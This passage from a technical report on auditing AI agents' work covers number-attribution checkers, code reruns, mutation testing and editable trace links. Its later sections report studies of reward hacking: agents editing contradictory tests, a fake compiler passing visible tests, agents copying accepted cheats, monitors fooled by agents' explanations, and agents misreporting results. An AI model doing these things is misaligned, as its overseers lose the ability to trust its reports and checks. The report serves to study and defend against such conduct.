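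Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured how often agents report a number that appears in the files but stands for something else. Annotators looked for the sources of 256 numbers from 18 of the papers that agents had written for the *Into the Unknown* benchmark. They excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Of the other 211, they traced 158 to the right result, found 47 in the files only as something else, and could not find 6 at all.

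Misattributed numbers made up 47 of the 53 unsupported ones, or 89%. The researchers had chosen the sample partly to test a checking program, so it was not representative. After correcting for this, they estimated the share at 81%. They could not classify any of the six missing numbers as invented. Some were quoted from earlier papers, and others seemed to be the results of calculations that the agent had never saved.

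The misattributed numbers had several kinds of source:

- A paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but the score belonged to the baseline that the method was supposed to beat.
- A result reported as the average over three random seeds came from only one of them.
- An error rate was really the standard deviation from a different experiment.
- A multiplier of 1.57 for the number of quantum operations matched only a log line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

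A program that checked only whether a number appeared somewhere in the result files would have accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Result files can contain so many numbers that almost any value turns up by chance. When the researchers changed the last digits of reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered numbers still matched a value in the files.

### Matching a number to its source

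Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the words around it in the files. It uses fixed rules and no language model. It ignores whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years. It searches only files that programs wrote, such as logs and tables of results, so the agent's own notes and code do not count as evidence.

The first step is the value match. Suppose the paper reports a value v to d decimal places. An entry in the files with the value u matches if it rounds to v:

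|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

For percentages, the checker also tries 100 × u, so 8.04% matches 0.0804. It then drops matches from bulk data, such as very long lists of numbers.

The second step gives each remaining match a context score. Let C be the set of meaningful words around the number in the paper, and E the set of words in the entry's label, its line and its file path. The score is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

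The score rises with the number of shared words and falls when either set contains many words the other lacks. The checker keeps the highest score, S.

The third step tests whether that score could be a coincidence. The checker makes up to ten decoys, which are copies of the claim with a slightly different value. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It scores each decoy in the same way and calculates

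p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least S) / (1 + number of decoys)

With ten decoys, p is 1/11, or about 0.09, if the real number beats them all, and at least 0.18 if it does not.

The checker then gives one of three verdicts:

- **Certified:** S is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1.
- **Untraced:** no entry outside the bulk data matches the value.
- **Unattributed:** the value matches, but the claim fails the score test or the decoy test.

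In one of the paper's worked examples, an agent reported that the "half-chain entropy", a quantity from physics, rose to 0.8749 bits. Two entries matched. The better one, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits" with the value 0.87487, scored 0.38. No decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the claim. In the other example, an agent reported a result of 0.1000 for part of its model. This matched 24 entries, but the best, a configuration setting, scored only 0.11, so the checker left the claim unattributed. The annotators agreed with both verdicts.

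The same arithmetic gives a worse answer for the pump. Suppose the report's sentence contains the words "alarm", "sounds", "seconds", "blocked" and "line", and the entry contains "alarm", "delay", "seconds", "pump" and "B". They share two words out of eight, so the score is 2 / (√8 × √5), or about 0.32. If no decoy scored as high, the checker would certify D2. The checker has no rule that the pump configuration must match, and one wrong letter among several words barely changes the score. It shows which entry it matched, so a reviewer who looked at the file path could still notice that the measurement came from pump B.

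D1 and D3 are beyond this checker because neither depends on a reported number.

### What the checker's verdicts are worth

Annotators judged 78 of the 85 certified claims traceable, or 92%. The researchers had fixed the rules before labeling any claims, and the result was similar on papers they had set aside, where 27 of 29 certified claims were traceable. The context score contributes most to separating right sources from wrong ones. The decoy test mainly helps reject numbers that are wrong altogether, cutting the share of them that the checker certifies from 18.9% to 1.3%.

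The drawback is that the checker certifies only about 23% of the results in a paper. It left 126 of the 211 labeled claims uncertified, but annotators had traced 80 of those to the right source, so reading "not verified" as "false" would have been wrong for most of them.

The checker can miss a good source. When a sentence reports several numbers, many of its words are unrelated to any one of them, which lowers the score. In a table of similar results, a decoy may match a neighboring cell just as well. Sometimes a log line shares more words with the claim than the real source does. An uncertified number is therefore a reason to check the files, but it is very little evidence about the agent's honesty.

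A language model recognizes far more of the traceable claims than the checker does, but it also accepts more unsupported ones. For each claim, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same sentence and candidate entries that the annotators had seen. It recognized 95% of the traceable claims and accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. All 19 were misattributed numbers.

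The checker and the model work better together. In the part of the sample not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 claims that both accepted were traceable. A team could use the checker to certify what it can, the model to sort the rest, and a person to review the claims the model does not accept. The person should also check a sample of the claims the model accepts, because about a fifth of those acceptances would be wrong.

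The checker's results also raise a question about the benchmark's own judge. The judge's evaluation includes only two or three questions per paper about where numbers came from, and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 14% of them. Yet the checker certified only 14% of the numbers in that agent's papers, compared with 76% for GPT-6 Astra and 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 may report its main results more carefully than its other numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they read only 14 of its uncertified numbers by hand.

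Claude Opus 5.5 also served as the second judge for 30 of the papers, and it was most lenient with Anthropic's agents. The failure rate it assigned them was 8.6 percentage points lower than the first judge's, compared with 2.2 points lower for OpenAI's agents. The difference could reflect bias toward Anthropic's agents, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The researchers did not determine which judge was right where the two disagreed.

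### Reading the code and running it again

A number can come from the run the paper names and still mislead, because the code may not do what the paper describes. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReAgent, a system that looks for such mismatches. It first extracts the paper's claims and finds the code that should implement each one. It then checks, without running the code, for missing components, settings that differ from the paper's, hard-coded results, and leaks of test data into training.

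ReAgent then reruns the experiments. One agent plans what to run and what result to expect, and another installs the software and runs it. The second agent may fix a file path but may not change the method. The system records each claim as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced.

The researchers tried it on papers from AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve on published machine-learning results. They had to exclude 92 of its 188 code repositories, mostly because the data or trained models were unavailable. They then audited the other 96 by hand, with help from Claude models that suggested possible problems:

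| | Reproduced its numbers | Did not reproduce | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code consistent with the paper | 25 | 43 | 68 |
| Code inconsistent with the paper | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 33 | 63 | 96 |

The eight inconsistent repositories that reproduced the reported numbers are the most troubling, because rerunning the code would reassure a reader even though the paper is wrong about how those numbers were produced. One paper in the collection credited an improvement to a particular way of adding features to the data, but its code used a different technique. Anyone who tried the paper's method elsewhere would be testing something that had never produced the reported result.

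A successful rerun is weak evidence that the paper describes its code correctly. Repositories consistent with their papers reproduced their numbers 37% of the time and inconsistent ones 29%, a small gap for so few repositories.

A failed rerun is also ambiguous, because missing files and broken evaluation scripts caused most of the failures. One paper reported an image-quality score of 32.24, and ReAgent got 30.66. But the repository's file for a trained model contained a web page instead, so ReAgent could run only the last stage of the process. It recorded the claim as blocked rather than mismatched.

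The audit itself is sometimes wrong. ReAgent judged the code correctly for 78% of the repositories and the rerun correctly for 91%, but judged both correctly for only 71%. Its scores imply that it found 23 of the 28 inconsistent repositories and wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 consistent ones. Codex, a general coding agent using the same model, judged both correctly for 35%. A team could use ReAgent to decide which repositories to read first, but about two in five of its warnings about the code would be false.

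Rerunning also requires a rule about how much the reviewer may repair. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out such rules for conferences that award badges to papers with working code. The reviewer may count only output they generated themselves, not files of finished results. They may install a missing library or correct a path, but the paper cannot receive a badge for working code if a repair changes the algorithm, the metric or the main data processing.

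An agent following these rules matched the human decision on the exact badge for 71% of 60 papers. That may be better than it sounds, because two of the researchers agreed on only 54% of badges when they tried an earlier draft of the rules on 24 papers. They reached full agreement only after clarifying the rules.

For the pump, ReAgent would have a good chance of finding D3, because it looks for components that the program never uses, and the code that refuses a dose never calls the logging function. Finding D2 depends on how the reviewer reruns the measurement. Repeating it on the delivered pump would give the right delay, but rerunning the agent's script on pump B would give about 1.3 seconds again. D1 would probably go undetected, because T11 would pass again.

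### Whether the linked test could fail

To check whether T11's result is good evidence that the alarm works, an engineer can break the alarm on purpose and run T11 again. This is called mutation testing, and each broken copy of the program is a mutant. A test "kills" a mutant by failing on it, and a mutant "survives" if every test passes.

Suppose the engineer adds a 5-second pause before the alarm. This mutant violates R2 whatever the pump's real delay is, because the alarm can no longer sound within 2 seconds. T11 checks only that the alarm sounds, so it still passes, the mutant survives, and the engineer has found D1.

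The engineer then adds a timer to T11, and the test fails on the mutant. This proves that T11 can now detect an alarm 5 seconds late, but not that its time limit is right. The test would also fail on this mutant if the limit were mistakenly set to 4 seconds. A pause just long enough to break the 2-second limit would be a better check.

*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) defines two measures for a whole set of tests. If V is the number of mutants that run at all, R the number whose changed code the tests reach, and K the number they kill, then

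- mutation score = K / V
- kill rate on reached mutants = K / R

If the pump's tests reach eight of ten mutants and kill six, the mutation score is 60% and the kill rate on reached mutants is 75%. *MuMuTestUp* (2026), which describes a system for updating tests, treats mutants that no test reached differently from those that tests reached but did not kill. The two unreached mutants here require more tests, while the tests that reached the other two probably need stricter oracles, as T11 does.

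A score of 100% is not always possible. Suppose the program starts the alarm once it has counted "at least 3" high pressure readings, and a mutant changes this to "exactly 3". If the count goes up one at a time and the alarm stays on once it starts, the mutant behaves just like the original and no test can kill it. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) lists such equivalent mutants among the known limitations of the method.

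The choice of mutants matters more for the pump. Standard tools make simple changes, such as swapping "less than" for "less than or equal to" or deleting a function call. Deleting the call that sounds the alarm would make T11 fail, so a standard tool could report that T11 works. But none of these changes is likely to make the alarm several seconds late. Someone has to read R2, notice its time limit and create a mutant that violates it.

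Even a careful set of mutants would not expose D3. T12 tests the logging function directly, so it would kill mutants that break that function. The fault is a missing call in the code that refuses a dose, and mutation testing only changes existing code. A test that submitted an excessive dose and then checked for a log entry would expose D3 without any mutants. D2 is a measurement, so mutation testing doesn't apply to it.

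### How strong agents' tests are

Tests like T11 have been common in agents' work. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) examined 86,156 sets of changes to test files that five coding agents had submitted to 2,807 public software projects. In 80.2% of them, the new lines contained only weak checks or none. A weak check might confirm that a result exists without comparing it with the expected value.

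That figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the researchers looked only at the lines an agent had added, and an existing test file may already contain good checks. New test files avoid this difficulty, and the share of them with a strong check ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex also supplied 65% of the submissions, which lowers the overall result. The data end in July 2025, and newer agents have since replaced the ones studied.

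The researchers sorted the checks by form, using a program that agreed with human labels 87% of the time. Form is only a rough guide to strength. T11 would count as weak if it tested whether "the alarm is on" is true, and as strong if it compared the alarm's state with the value "on", but the second version would still not check the time.

*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, contains a more extreme case. GPT-5.4 wrote a test for a function that processes incoming mail. All the messages in the test had already been seen, so the function had nothing to do, and the test checked that it returned 0. The benchmark then replaced the whole function with `return 0`, and the test still passed. Even this crude mutant would catch a test that checks nothing, but it would not catch T11, because T11 fails if the alarm code is gone.

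*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measures whether agents can write tests that detect violations of particular requirements. Agents received detailed specifications for 165 applications, without the code, and had to write a full set of tests. Each application had an average of 74 mutants, which are versions of the program altered to break one requirement. For instance, one program was supposed to accept several files at once, and its mutant ignored the second file. Claude Opus 5 wrote a test with two files and detected the mutant, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested only one file and missed it.

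Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall mutation score, at 55.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 50.1%. The other four agents scored below 40%. Misunderstanding the specifications was not the main reason the tests missed faults, at least for the better agents. On a correct program, 96% of Claude Opus 5's tests passed, and programs it wrote from the same specifications passed 92% of the benchmark's own tests. A reviewer who saw that nearly all of an agent's tests were valid could easily overestimate how many faults they would catch.

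These scores do not show that people would do better. The benchmark's own tests kill every mutant because the researchers discarded any mutant that the intended test missed. Leith (2026), in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored*, made a direct comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written a software tool over several weeks, along with its tests. Leith compared those tests with human-written ones from Django and Pandas, two long-established projects, using mutants of the code that had changed when each test was added:

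| Tests from | Mutants killed | Tests that failed when Leith undid the original code change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's tool | 53.2% | 96.6% |
| Django | 48.0% | 97.7% |
| Pandas | 45.0% | 95.4% |

Well-regarded human-written tests therefore also missed about half of the mutants. Leith notes that nobody has established what kill rate is good enough, so a score is mainly useful for comparison with other tests of similar code. In all three projects, the main reason for the misses in the last column was that the test ran the changed code but its oracle didn't distinguish the old behavior from the new.

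*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) also found useful tests in agents' bug fixes. These tests killed 68.1% of 1,962 mutants, compared with 45.6% for the tests already in the same files. The mutants were in code that the agents had just changed, which gave the new tests an advantage.

Together, these results suggest that recent agents write tests about as well as people do during ordinary development, and that tests from either source can't be relied on to detect a violated requirement. For software that could injure someone, a passing test is much better evidence if a reviewer has seen it fail on a suitable mutant.

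### Language models as reviewers of assurance cases

Mutation testing checks one thing about one test, but an assurance case may contain hundreds of steps, many of which need judgment. Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could do some of that work by having four models review four published cases, once for each of the four review steps in the GSN standard. They used three kinds of instructions and ran each combination five times, for a total of 960 reviews.

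One of the researchers rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful it was. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 1.95 when given step-by-step instructions and an example. Its reviews scored well for being informative but usually closer to 3 for usefulness. The models' reviews often raised problems with supporting documents that the models had not been given.

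The reviews also contained factual errors. One case, for a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers, has two goals with the same label. The first, about preventing too large a dose, has no supporting argument. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both reported this, but Gemini wrongly added that the second, about too small a dose, had no support either. All four models sometimes missed unsupported goals, even though a simple program can find them from the diagram.

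The models also scored the cases, and their scores agreed with each other about as often as they would by chance. If a team accepted a case based on a single model's score, its decision would depend heavily on which model it had picked.

The study did not measure what share of real flaws the models found, because no list of the flaws existed. The study's other models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are as outdated as DeepSeek-R1. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes about structure but would still need the evidence. A model given only the pump's case could generate the right questions for D1, D2 and D3: whether T11 measures time, which configuration gave the 1.3 seconds, and what makes the refusal code write to the log. To answer them, it would have to open the test, the result file and the code.

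### Building the links during the work

All of these methods start from a finished report, whereas ScientistOne, a research system from Google Cloud, records the evidence for each claim as it writes. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) calls its rule Chain-of-Evidence, which requires every claim to lead through a recorded chain to a source such as a log line or a published paper. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) divides this into completeness, meaning every claim has a chain, and correctness, meaning the chain supports the claim.

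The system writes a paper in several steps:

1. It drafts a plain-language account of the research and attaches a tag to each factual claim, naming the log line, score, experiment or reference behind it.
2. A program checks that every tagged item exists and that the main score is the one the best run achieved.
3. A language model looks for exaggeration, contradictions and missing comparisons.
4. The system corrects or removes the claims that fail and repeats the checks.
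5. It turns the account into a paper and compares each claim with its source once more, since rewriting can introduce new errors.

The tags helped with numbers. The system's 15 test papers contained 639 numerical claims, and 627 of them matched the log line given in their tag. Most of the other 12 were false alarms, such as a graphics card's memory size that the program had wrongly treated as a result.

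Meng and colleagues also compared ScientistOne with four other research systems on the same five tasks. ScientistOne's reported scores held up in all 12 papers whose results they could reliably reproduce, and none of its 337 references was fabricated. The other systems' scores held up in 5 to 11 of 12 papers, and 21% of one system's references were fabricated.

AI Scientist-v2 showed how a system that writes first and looks for evidence later can misattribute results. Its writing model received summaries from every stage of the research and sometimes picked the most favorable number. In one paper it reported a score of 25.39 from a side experiment, but the code it submitted scored 22.79.

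Method descriptions were harder to get right. Judge models found that 14 of ScientistOne's 15 papers described their code correctly, compared with 3 to 12 for the other systems. The remaining paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed set of routing rules that never called one. ScientistOne's own verifier had missed this mismatch.

The same team designed the system, the rule and the audit, and had to adapt the rival systems to tasks they were not built for. Adapting them may have hurt some of their results, and the researchers say that two of AI Scientist-v2's results are not comparable for this reason. The difference in references is more convincing, because whether a reference exists is a yes-or-no question.

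The check on numbers is also narrower than a reader might assume from the figure of 627 out of 639. It tests whether the number in the sentence is within 5% of the number in the tagged line, but not whether that line belongs to the experiment in the sentence. The pump's report could tag "1.3 seconds" with the line from pump B, and D2 would pass because the numbers match, unless the language model noticed the wrong configuration.

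Catching D1 would also depend on that model, because a tag linking "all 12 tests pass" to the test log would be correct. The audit that compares methods with code might also miss D3, because it flags a mismatch only when the paper describes a fundamentally different algorithm, and the pump's code is missing only one function call.

ScientistOne keeps its raw scores in a read-only record, so the writing model can't change them, but it still chooses which line of the record each claim links to.

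## What links are worth when the agent can edit them

Most checks on agents compare a claim with links, tests and result files that the agent can also edit. ScientistOne's scores are an exception because they are read-only.

### Why a pass can stop being informative

A check computes its result from the claim c, the links l, the tests t and the stored records r:

f(c, l, t, r) = pass or fail

An agent that can write all four inputs can make almost any claim pass, true or false, whereas if it can write only the claim, a false one passes only when it happens to fit the other three inputs. Sion and April (2026) make a similar point about tests alone in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, where they argue that far more programs pass a visible set of tests than meet the specification, because tests sample only a small part of the possible inputs.

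A pass may still be worth something, depending on how often false claims fail in practice. Let p be the share of claims that are true, s the share of true claims that pass and q the share of false claims that pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a passing claim is true is

P(true | pass) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)q)

Suppose that 80% of claims are true and that true claims always pass. Out of 1,000 claims, 800 are then true and 200 are false:

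| False claims that pass | Claims that pass, of 1,000 | False claims among them | Chance that a passing claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 800 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 10% | 820 | 20 | 0.976 |
| 50% | 900 | 100 | 0.889 |
| 90% | 980 | 180 | 0.816 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 200 | 0.800 |

Without the check, a reader would give each claim an 80% chance of being true. A pass raises that to 97.6% if 10% of false claims pass, but only to 81.6% if 90% do. The weaker check also has the higher pass rate, 98% instead of 82%, so a manager who judged agents by their pass rates would find the weaker check more reassuring.

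Only the ratio of s to q matters, so a strict check can be useful even if it leaves many true claims unverified. A check that passes half of the true claims and 5% of the false ones also gives 97.6%.

False claims can pass because the check is weak or because the agent has edited what it reads. Suppose that 10% of ordinary mistakes get through, and that a false claim always gets through once the agent has edited the records to fit it. If e is the share of false claims for which the agent does this, then

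q = 0.1(1 − e) + e = 0.1 + 0.9e

If the agent edits the records for 5% of its false claims, a passing claim is still true 96.5% of the time. If it does so for half of them, the figure falls to 87.9%. The value of an editable link therefore depends largely on e, the share of false claims for which the agent edits the records, which is a property of the agent rather than the check.

Weak checks can do just as badly even when the agent edits nothing. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that a check that only looks for a reported number anywhere in the files accepts about nine in ten misattributed numbers.

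### Records an agent may be able to edit

For each of six kinds of record, the table lists the check that becomes unreliable if the agent can write that record, and what passing the check would no longer show about the pump.

| Writable record | Check that loses its force | What a pass no longer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Forward and backward checks, and any review of a test against its requirement | That R1 to R3 are what the hospital asked for |
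| Trace link | Forward and backward checks | That the code linked to R3 has anything to do with logging refusals |
| Test | The test run | That the alarm meets R2 |
| Stored result | Matching the report to the logs and result files | That any run measured 1.3 seconds |
| Suspect-link mark | Review of links after a change | That anyone looked at the dose-limit code after the agent edited it |
| Gate settings | Every check that the gate should enforce | That the other checks ran, or could have blocked the release |

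If the agent can edit only the stored results, only the links, or only the tests, engineers can often check what it edited in another way. They can rerun a test to check a stored result, use a coverage tool to expose a false link, and use mutation testing to expose a test that checks too little. But each of these checks has its own inputs, which an agent with access to the whole project may also be able to edit.

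Requirements are harder to replace, because every other check uses them as its standard. Sion and April propose that, before any code exists, a person approve a list of what must be demonstrated, so the agent cannot later tailor the claims to what it has built.

Gate settings are easy to overlook because in many projects they are kept in ordinary text files. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, studied 8,031 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) in which agents had edited configuration files. The files that control automatic building, testing and release accounted for 3.25% of the agents' changes. Builds succeeded about as often after changes to these files (75.59%) as after other changes (74.87%), and Ghaleb concludes that the configuration changes are as reliable as regular code. But loosening a gate makes a build more likely to succeed, so we can't tell from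 the success rate whether any of the edits weakened a check. Agents often have good reasons to change these settings, such as a project's move to a new version of a tool.

### How often agents alter or sidestep tests

Reward hacking means passing a check without doing the work it is meant to verify. The best evidence of it in coding agents involves software tests.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by taking tasks from two coding benchmarks and altering the tests to contradict the written requirements. Agents could edit the test files but were told not to, and were told to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore meant that the agent had violated the requirements.

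On 349 repairs to real software projects, GPT-5 passed the tests 76% of the time when one expected value was wrong and 54% when two checks contradicted each other. On short programming puzzles with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9% of the time. In the repairs with contradictory checks, Claude and Qwen models edited the tests in more than 79% of their passes, while OpenAI's models used a wider mix of methods.

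The researchers then varied the agents' access to the tests. Making the tests read-only stopped the edits without hurting honest performance, but some agents still passed in other ways. Hiding the tests cut the pass rate to nearly zero, but agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. When the researchers left access unchanged but let agents hand a faulty task to a person, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Some agents may therefore break the rules partly because they have no accepted way to report that they are stuck.

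In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when agents work towards tests they can see. The benchmark's 30 tasks range from a small program that reads a data format to an entire operating-system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately. Hidden tests check the same features in combinations that the specification already requires to work. The researchers call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap.

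Nearly all the agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gap between the two scores was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

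The measure's name is misleading because most of the gap came from agents building features that worked individually but failed when combined. Deliberate exploits were rare. In the clearest one, an agent delivered a "compiler" that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The program managing the search kept the fake because it scored higher on the visible tests. Selecting work by its pass rate can therefore raise q even if the agent rarely tries to cheat.

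Adding more visible tests did not reliably narrow the gap. On a database task, adding tests of combined features cut it from 35 points to 9, but on the compiler task it grew by 25 points.

Both benchmarks tested models that newer ones have since replaced. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes a reward hacking benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The benchmark covers 20 models and reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Some of the results are:

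| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the best models are uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also counts behavior other than interference with a check. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was using.

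None of these rates is a direct estimate of e. Gray Swan's is a share of all runs, including those in which the agent succeeds honestly. Suppose an agent completes 950 of 1,000 tasks honestly, cheats on 40 and admits failure on 10. It cheats in only 4% of runs, but if it reports those 40 tasks as complete, all of its false claims come with cheating. *ImpossibleBench* covers only tasks that an agent cannot pass honestly, which is closer to what e describes, but contradictory tests are unusual and the models are old.

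### Instructions, teammates and ordinary projects

The rate also depends on what agents believe will count as success. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

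This is a problem for any estimate of q. If a team tests its gate on a few agents working alone and finds that 10% of false claims pass, that rate could rise sharply once agents share a project and one of them has left a successful cheat where others can read it.

In ordinary projects there is less sign of large-scale test tampering by agents. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, compared 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects. When an agent had taken part, the odds of modifying existing tests were 24% to 30% lower and the odds of deleting tests were 23% to 49% lower, for changes of the same size in the same project. Agents more often added new tests instead.

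The counts cover only changes that projects accepted, so reviewers may already have rejected the worst edits. The counts also don't distinguish good edits from bad ones. Milanese and colleagues cite an earlier study of Java programs in which people deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the code under test no longer existed, so a rule against deleting tests would block a lot of legitimate work.

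User complaints are weaker evidence. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model labeled 45 of them (1.2%) as test tampering. Nobody has verified the reports, and users who never compare the old test with the new one won't know to report tampering.

### The missing measurements for trace links

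All of this research concerns tests or other tasks, and no published study seems to have measured how often agents edit trace links to make a check pass. Most research on agents and links has addressed other questions, such as how well agents recover missing links, which Banerjee and colleagues measured. Their results show how often agents are wrong, but not what agents do when a gate requires a complete matrix.

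Agents may edit links more readily than tests. Many instructions forbid changing the tests, whereas writing links is often part of the agent's job. A false link also doesn't affect how the program runs. But agents may be under less pressure to produce complete matrices than to pass tests, since developers more often judge their work by the tests. Neither argument is strong enough to justify estimating how often agents edit links from how often they edit tests.

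An experiment could follow the design of *ImpossibleBench*. Researchers would give agents a program with no code for one of its requirements, forbid them from adding any, and ask for a matrix that passes a completeness check. Any agent that passed would have entered a false link or changed the requirement. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) similarly builds detectable opportunities to cheat into its tasks, so that a program can count the cases without a person or a model having to recognize them. A fair experiment on links would also let agents report the gap, and would include a group with no completeness check, to separate careless links from those made to pass the check.

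### Mistakes that editable links still expose

The best argument for keeping editable links is that most unsupported claims may well be mistakes. An agent that forgets to write a test for R3 will usually leave an empty cell in the matrix, and the forward check will find it even though the agent could have filled it in.

Such omissions are common. Dipongkor and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, examined 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents. When agents changed code that already had test files, they also changed tests only 49.6% of the time. Existing tests ran only 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python, and in 64.8% of the Python pull requests they ran none. Not every change needs a new test, but a list of changed code that no test covers would give a reviewer somewhere to start, and making the list does not require a trustworthy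 agent.

The argument is weaker for mistakes that leave no gap, such as D1 and D3, which both pass the matrix although the agent has hidden nothing. The argument is also weaker when the agent must pass the check. An agent that sees "R3 has no test" can write a proper test or just fill the cell, which takes less work. A team could make the second response less likely by running some checks only after the agent has finished and sending the results to a person.

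### Cheaper audits

Links also save a reviewer time, even when some of them are wrong. A link from R2 to T11 gives the reviewer one test to read instead of twelve. *Externalizing Requirement-to-Repair Artifacts as Observable Traces for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) describes THEMIS, a system that extends this idea to bug fixes by recording how the requirement was interpreted before the edit, the repair with its rationale, and the evidence gathered afterwards. A reviewer can then see whether a bad repair began with a misreading of the requirement.

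A small audit can reveal that a check has stopped working. In the example where 90% of false claims pass, about 18% of passing claims are false. A reviewer who picks ten passing claims at random, and can recognize a false one from its evidence, has an 87% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.816¹⁰). If only 10% of false claims pass, the chance is about 22%. Finding several false claims in a small sample would be a good reason to distrust the rest.

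A link helps a reviewer check a claim only if the reviewer opens the evidence and the agent has not edited that too. A reviewer who follows a link to a stored result and finds the expected number has learned little if the agent could write the file. Rerunning the test would be better, as would checking claims that the agent did not suggest.

### What version history preserves

Most software projects use version control, which keeps earlier copies of every committed file. If the agent weakens T11, a reviewer can compare the two versions and see the change. The same is true of any requirement, link or gate setting kept under version control. Many traceability tools and test logs are kept outside it, and an agent with enough access can rewrite the version history itself. Signed records can make such rewriting detectable.

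Someone also has to read and understand the history. Zhong and colleagues used Claude models as monitors to look for cheating in complete transcripts of the agents' work. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of cases on the short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the repairs to real projects. In some missed cases, a monitor had accepted the agent's explanation for its change. A reviewer should therefore compare an edited test with the original requirement before reading the agent's reasons for editing it.

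Asking an agent whether it did something wrong is not a reliable check. Britain's AI Security Institute counted how often models broke the rules in its cybersecurity tests, using a monitor that may have missed some cases. All five models broke them at least once. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, when asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

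A history that other agents can read may spread the problem. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a cheat labeled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Keeping the old versions helps an auditor, but hiding rejected work from the next agent may be safer.

### People edit their records too

Much of this problem predates agents. Human teams have also filled in matrices shortly before an audit, and their managers could change requirements, tests and gate settings. It would be unfair to reject an agent's matrix because the agent could edit it while accepting a person's matrix made in the same way. The lower rates of test deletion that Milanese and colleagues found are also a reason not to assume that agents are worse.

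The comparison is less reassuring because engineers face consequences that agents do not. An engineer who signs a false test record can lose a job or a license, and an investigator can question that engineer years later. An agent has neither to lose, and its session may end before anyone reads the report. Agents also work much faster, so a reviewer who could keep up with one engineer's edits may not keep up with an agent's.

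A human team's bad habits may stay within one company, but thousands of projects can use the same model. If that model tends to fill empty matrix cells with false links to pass a gate, those links will appear in all of those projects at about the same time. A second copy of the model may accept the same false links, so the choice of verifier matters.

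## Evidence records tied to the code and kept from the agent

An agent that can write to a project's files can cite an old test run as evidence for new code, or type "all tests passed" into a log that no test produced. A team can catch outdated results by attaching each test result to the exact code it covers. It can catch fake logs by having a separate program record the results and sign them with a key that the agent can't read.

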